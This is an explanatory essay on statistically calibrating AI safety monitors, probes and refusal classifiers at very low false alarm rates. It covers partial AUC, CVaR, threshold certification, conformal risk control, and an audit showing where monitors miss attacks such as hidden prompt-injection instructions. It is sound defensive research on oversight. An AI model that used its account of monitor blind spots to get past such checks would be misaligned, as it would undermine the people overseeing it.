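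Developers could extend the comparison of average loss and CVaR suggested earlier by trying each objective with both a mean and a rolling window across tokens. Each probe would need the same false alarm rate on short and long harmless texts separately, because a threshold set on short prompts can fail badly on long ones.

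## False alarms at very low alarm rates

Harmful requests are so rare in ordinary traffic that even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 exchanges it raises 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, or about 110 false alarms for each true one. If π is the harmful share of traffic and the detection rate is 1 minus the miss rate, then

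false alarms per true alarm = (1 − π) × false alarm rate / (π × detection rate)

Perfect detection would reduce the ratio of false to true alarms only to 100. Cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of ten would reduce the ratio to 11, and equal numbers of true and false alarms would require a false alarm rate of about 0.0009%.

Whether 110 false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm does. Taken together, these alarms are worth raising if a miss is more than 110 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers another automatic check, but much more if it cuts off a user with a legitimate question.

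### Refusal rates in production

Anthropic has published refusal rates on real traffic for several versions of its classifiers. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that refusals were highest for a prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic, and lowest for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. That increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. It was larger for questions about chemistry.

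In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four newer systems. An exchange classifier, in their terms, reads the model's reply together with the prompt.

| System | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers (the older design) | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
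| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. A fairer comparison is with the paper's own version of the older design, which gives a reduction of about a third. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it, so its main advantage over them on these measures was lower cost.

These rates include correct refusals, but if one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, at most one in 50 refusals by the final system is correct.

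The final system's probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. When the score exceeds a threshold, a text classifier reads the exchange, and the system refuses only if a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's log-odds is high enough. In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The combined score was too low for a refusal in about 99% of those, which left 0.05% of all exchanges flagged.

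This arrangement makes the text classifier's task easier. If the probe forwards the one harmful exchange in 100,000, the classifier has to find it among 5,500. But the cascade cannot catch an attack that the probe fails to forward, so the probe's threshold has to be low and the final one high. The classifier's check helps only if the classifier and the probe make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than the scores of two text classifiers were with each other.

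### Why an overall tail objective can fail

At a low false alarm rate, the alarm threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. A tail objective over all examples may leave these cases out, because its tail can consist of misses, false alarms or both.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, and further training changes a detector's scores as follows.

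| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 980 ordinary attacks | 90% | 90% |
| Score of 20 disguised attacks | 1% | 5% |
| Score of 990 ordinary harmless prompts | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Score of 10 difficult harmless prompts | 80% | 93% |
| Average loss | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 4.61 | 3.00 |
| AUROC | 0.9998 | 0.990 |
| Attacks caught with at most 5 false alarms | 98% | 0% |

The 20 disguised attacks fill the tail before and after, so CVaR improves no matter how high the ten difficult harmless prompts score, as long as their losses stay below those of the attacks. Those ten prompts now score higher than every attack, so a threshold that flags at most five of them has to be above 93%, where it catches no attacks.

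Average loss improves too, so this isn't a reason to prefer the average. Applying CVaR to the attacks and the average to the harmless prompts wouldn't help either, because the ten difficult prompts make up only 1% of the harmless average. That combination suits developers who worry mainly about rare attacks. An objective for low false alarm rates needs to include a tail loss over the harmless prompts.

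### Partial AUC as CVaR over harmless cases

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. Partial AUC is the part of that area where the false alarm rate is between 0 and some limit β. Dividing it by β gives the average detection rate over that range, which equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a harmless case drawn at random from the top fraction β of harmless scores. In the example above with β = 1%, this average falls from 98% to 0.

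As with counts of errors, training replaces the count of correctly ordered pairs with a surrogate loss on each pair. If sᵢ is the score of a harmful example and sⱼ that of a harmless one, a common choice is

ℓ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = max(0, 1 − (sᵢ − sⱼ))²

which falls as the harmful example's lead grows. The partial AUC objective averages this loss over every harmful example paired with each of the top-scoring harmless ones.

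*When AUC meets DRO* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that this objective is a form of CVaR. For a given harmful example, the harmless examples with the highest scores also have the largest pair losses. Averaging the pair losses over the top-scoring fraction β of harmless examples therefore gives the average of the worst fraction β of losses, which is CVaR at α = β. For instance, if a harmful example scores 0.6 and four harmless ones score 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the pair losses are 0.25, 0.36, 0.81 and 1.44. At β = 50%, the objective uses the harmless scores 0.5 and 0.8, and the CVaR is (0.81 + 1.44)/2, or about 1.13.

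With n harmful and m harmless examples, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns the objective into

(1/n) × sum over i of min over ηᵢ of { ηᵢ + [sum over j of max(0, ℓ(sᵢ − sⱼ) − ηᵢ)] / (βm) }

Training works as it does for ordinary CVaR, except that each harmful example has its own running cut-off ηᵢ and the detector learns from pairs of examples.

Zhu and colleagues also replace CVaR with the tilted loss. When the tilt is near 0, the objective approximates full AUROC. When the tilt is very large, it compares each harmful example only with the highest-scoring harmless one. Two-way partial AUC adds a tail over the harmful examples, so training concentrates on low-scoring harmful examples and high-scoring harmless ones.

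A very small β makes training slow. If a batch contains 32 harmless examples and β is 0.1%, a harmful example has a pair above its cut-off only about once in 31 batches. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the number of training steps is proportional to 1/β, so it is 300 times as large at 0.1% as at 30%.

### Tests of partial AUC against cross-entropy

Zhu and colleagues tested their methods on image classifiers with few positive examples. The table gives partial AUC (1 is perfect) for false alarm rates up to 30%.

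| Training objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.845 | 0.734 | 0.765 |
| Full AUROC, pairwise loss | 0.866 | 0.747 | 0.782 |
| Partial AUC, CVaR form | 0.877 | 0.755 | 0.809 |
| Partial AUC, tilted form | 0.869 | 0.747 | 0.778 |

The CVaR form did best on all three datasets. But on the two CIFAR datasets, training on full AUROC gave more than half of the improvement over cross-entropy, so much of the gain there seems to come from comparing pairs rather than from focusing on the tail. On the melanoma images, the spread between runs was about 0.025 for the CVaR form, nearly as large as its lead over full AUROC. The 30% limit on the false alarm rate is also hundreds of times the rates Anthropic works with.

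Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, applied two-way partial AUC to detectors of AI-written text. Here, AI-written texts correspond to harmful cases and human-written texts to harmless ones. They trained five language models of different sizes with cross-entropy and with a tilted form of two-way partial AUC. The table gives scores out of 100 for the region with at least 40% detection and at most 30% false alarms. The last two columns are averages over four collections of text from other sources.

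| Detector | Familiar text, cross-entropy | Familiar text, partial AUC | New sources, cross-entropy | New sources, partial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 92.0 | 91.8 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| TinyBERT | 92.2 | 91.9 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| distilRoBERTa | 98.0 | 97.4 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| ModernBERT | 98.4 | 98.4 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
| DeBERTa-V3-large | 96.2 | 98.6 | 21.1 | 30.3 |

Partial AUC clearly helped only the largest detector on familiar text. On new sources, it helped four of the five detectors, but every detector scored below 8 on two of the four collections. The training differed in more than the loss. For partial AUC, Thorat and Caines used a lower learning rate and filled half of each batch with AI-written text, which made up about a fifth of the training data. They also trained the four smaller detectors on cross-entropy before training them on partial AUC.

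Thorat and Caines's most striking result needs similar caution because it compares detectors built on different models. They set thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate on familiar student essays and applied them to essays from other sources. The false alarm rate was 2.98% for a DeBERTa detector trained on partial AUC and 92.88% for a ModernBERT detector trained on cross-entropy. Partial AUC still does much better when both detectors are DeBERTa, with a score of 88.9 on these essays compared with 59.6 for cross-entropy.

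*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tests something closer to a safety monitor, a probe that predicts whether a language model would refuse a request. When the probe was trained on partial AUC up to a 10% false alarm rate, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. In a version for a 5% limit, detection fell from 71.9% to 57.4%. The author, Xueping Gao, had seen the test results before running the 10% trial and treats it as exploratory.

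### An audit of activation monitors

Gao's October 2026 work is mainly an audit of monitors on four tasks. Gao set each threshold on separate calibration data so that, with 95% confidence, the false alarm rate would stay within a limit of 5% or 10%. The monitors in the table combine a probe with predictions from the visible text.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 10% budget | Actual false alarm rate, 10% budget |
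|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals by Llama-3.2-3B | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| An agent obeying an attacker's hidden instructions | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Failures of a web-browsing agent | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

None of the monitors met the standard Gao had set in advance, which was 80% detection at both budgets. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a low false alarm rate, because false alarm rates below 5% account for only a twentieth of the area. A detector that caught nothing up to a 5% false alarm rate and everything beyond it would still have an AUROC of 0.95.

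Cautious thresholds explain part of the poor detection. For high-stakes requests, Gao had only 69 harmless calibration cases, and the resulting threshold used less than a quarter of the 10% false-alarm budget. For refusals, the probe alone would have reached 81.3% detection at the 10% budget without the safety margin, but with 11.4% false alarms. At the 5% budget, it would have reached only 74.8% even without the margin, so the probe's ranking itself was too weak at that level.

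For hidden instructions, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate gave false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%) with the probe alone and 15 (20.0%) with the combined monitor. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. A different probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases with a successful attack. Gao labels the evidence insufficient because he had planned for at least 40 such cases.

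Repeated chances to raise an alarm are a further problem. If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate at each of ten independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%

If a detector has a 5% false alarm rate at each step, an agent that takes 20 independent steps has a 64.2% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance at 5% over ten steps would require a rate of about 0.5% per step. Even at 0.1% per step, an agent that takes 1,000 independent steps has a 63% chance of a false alarm. These chances are lower if false alarms tend to occur together. Gao's agent made ten attempts at each task, but Gao set the thresholds on the highest harmless score among the ten, so the accumulation of false alarms across attempts doesn't explain the rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

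### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

To certify a threshold, a developer can collect N independent harmless cases and place the threshold at the highest score among them. Consider the score that a share r of all harmless cases exceed. The true false alarm rate can be higher than r only if all N cases fall below that score, which has probability (1 − r)^N. For this to be at most δ,

N ≥ log δ / log(1 − r)

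At δ = 5%, which means 95% confidence, the minimum numbers are as follows.

| False alarm limit | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for the web-browsing agent, too few to support even a 10% limit on false alarms, so the monitors for that agent never raised an alarm.

With the minimum of 2,995 cases, the threshold is very cautious, and the true false alarm rate averages about 0.03%, a third of the limit. With about 15,700 cases, a developer can set the threshold at the tenth-highest score instead of the highest, and the average rises to about 0.06%. The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case.

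The certificate covers only traffic that resembles the calibration cases. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the two single-stage systems in their comparison to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but the systems refused less real traffic than that, 0.073% and 0.038%. On the hidden-instruction task, the false alarm rate was about twice the intended rate. On Thorat and Caines's new essays, it was three times the intended rate even for the better detector.

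### Conformal control of average loss

Conformal risk control is a more general way to choose a threshold. It puts a limit on the expected value of any bounded loss, provided the loss moves in one direction as the threshold changes. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, give a version with these steps:

1. Choose a limit r and a setting λ for which a higher value never lowers the loss on any example.
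2. Compute the loss Lᵢ(λ) on each of N calibration examples.
3. Add one imaginary example with the highest possible loss, B.
4. Pick the largest λ for which [B + L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ)]/(N + 1) is at most r.

The expected loss on the next example is then at most r. The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. The new example is therefore no more likely than any other to have a high loss, and the imaginary example accounts for the largest loss the new one could add. The proof also requires the most cautious setting to meet the limit.

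For misses, λ is the alarm threshold and the loss is 1 for each missed attack. With 999 known attacks and a limit of 5%, the detector may miss at most 49 of them. Lowering the threshold reduces the loss for misses but raises it for false alarms. The method doesn't cover a weighted sum of the two, because that sum can rise or fall as the threshold moves.

To limit false alarms to 0.1%, the conformal guarantee requires 999 harmless cases and the certificate requires 2,995. The conformal guarantee requires fewer because it is weaker, holding only on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With 999 cases and the threshold at the highest score, the true false alarm rate would exceed 0.1% for about 37% of those sets.

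### Conformal control of CVaR

Yeh and colleagues extend the method to CVaR by replacing each loss L with

t + max(0, L − t)/α

for a fixed number t. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the average of this quantity is never below CVaR, so a limit on the average is also a limit on CVaR. The developer must choose t without looking at the calibration data. For CVaR, the losses on some examples may rise with λ while others fall, if t is within a certain range.

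The extension adds nothing if the loss only counts errors, because CVaR then depends only on the error rate. It is useful for losses that measure severity, such as how harmful a response is. But dividing by α inflates the imaginary example. If losses run from 0 to 1, α is 1% and t is 0, that example counts as a loss of 100, so it adds 0.01 to the estimate even with 9,999 calibration examples.

Choosing the threshold after training can also worsen performance on the measure that has no limit. Yeh and colleagues address this by including calibration in training. One part of each batch sets λ, and another measures the resulting loss, which the model learns to reduce. In two tests, they report better average performance than with calibration after training. One test limited the miss rate for tumours in medical images, and the other limited the tail losses of a battery storage operator. A monitor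 could be trained the same way to raise fewer false alarms while limiting its miss rate.

An attacker who adapts breaks exchangeability. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid that assumption by adjusting λ after every example. If the adjusted loss is above the limit, λ moves towards caution, and otherwise it moves back. They prove that CVaR over the T examples so far exceeds its limit by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an opponent chooses the losses. For average loss, the bound on the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/T. These guarantees require bounded losses and a fully cautious setting, such as refusing everything, that minimises the loss.

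The constant is large when the tail is small. With losses between 0 and 1 and α = 5%, the bound guarantees an excess below 0.1 only after more than a million examples, though actual performance may be much better. The method also requires observing the loss after each example. Reviewers can check a monitor's alarms and count the false ones, but they may never learn of a missed attack, so online control is more practical for false alarms than for misses.
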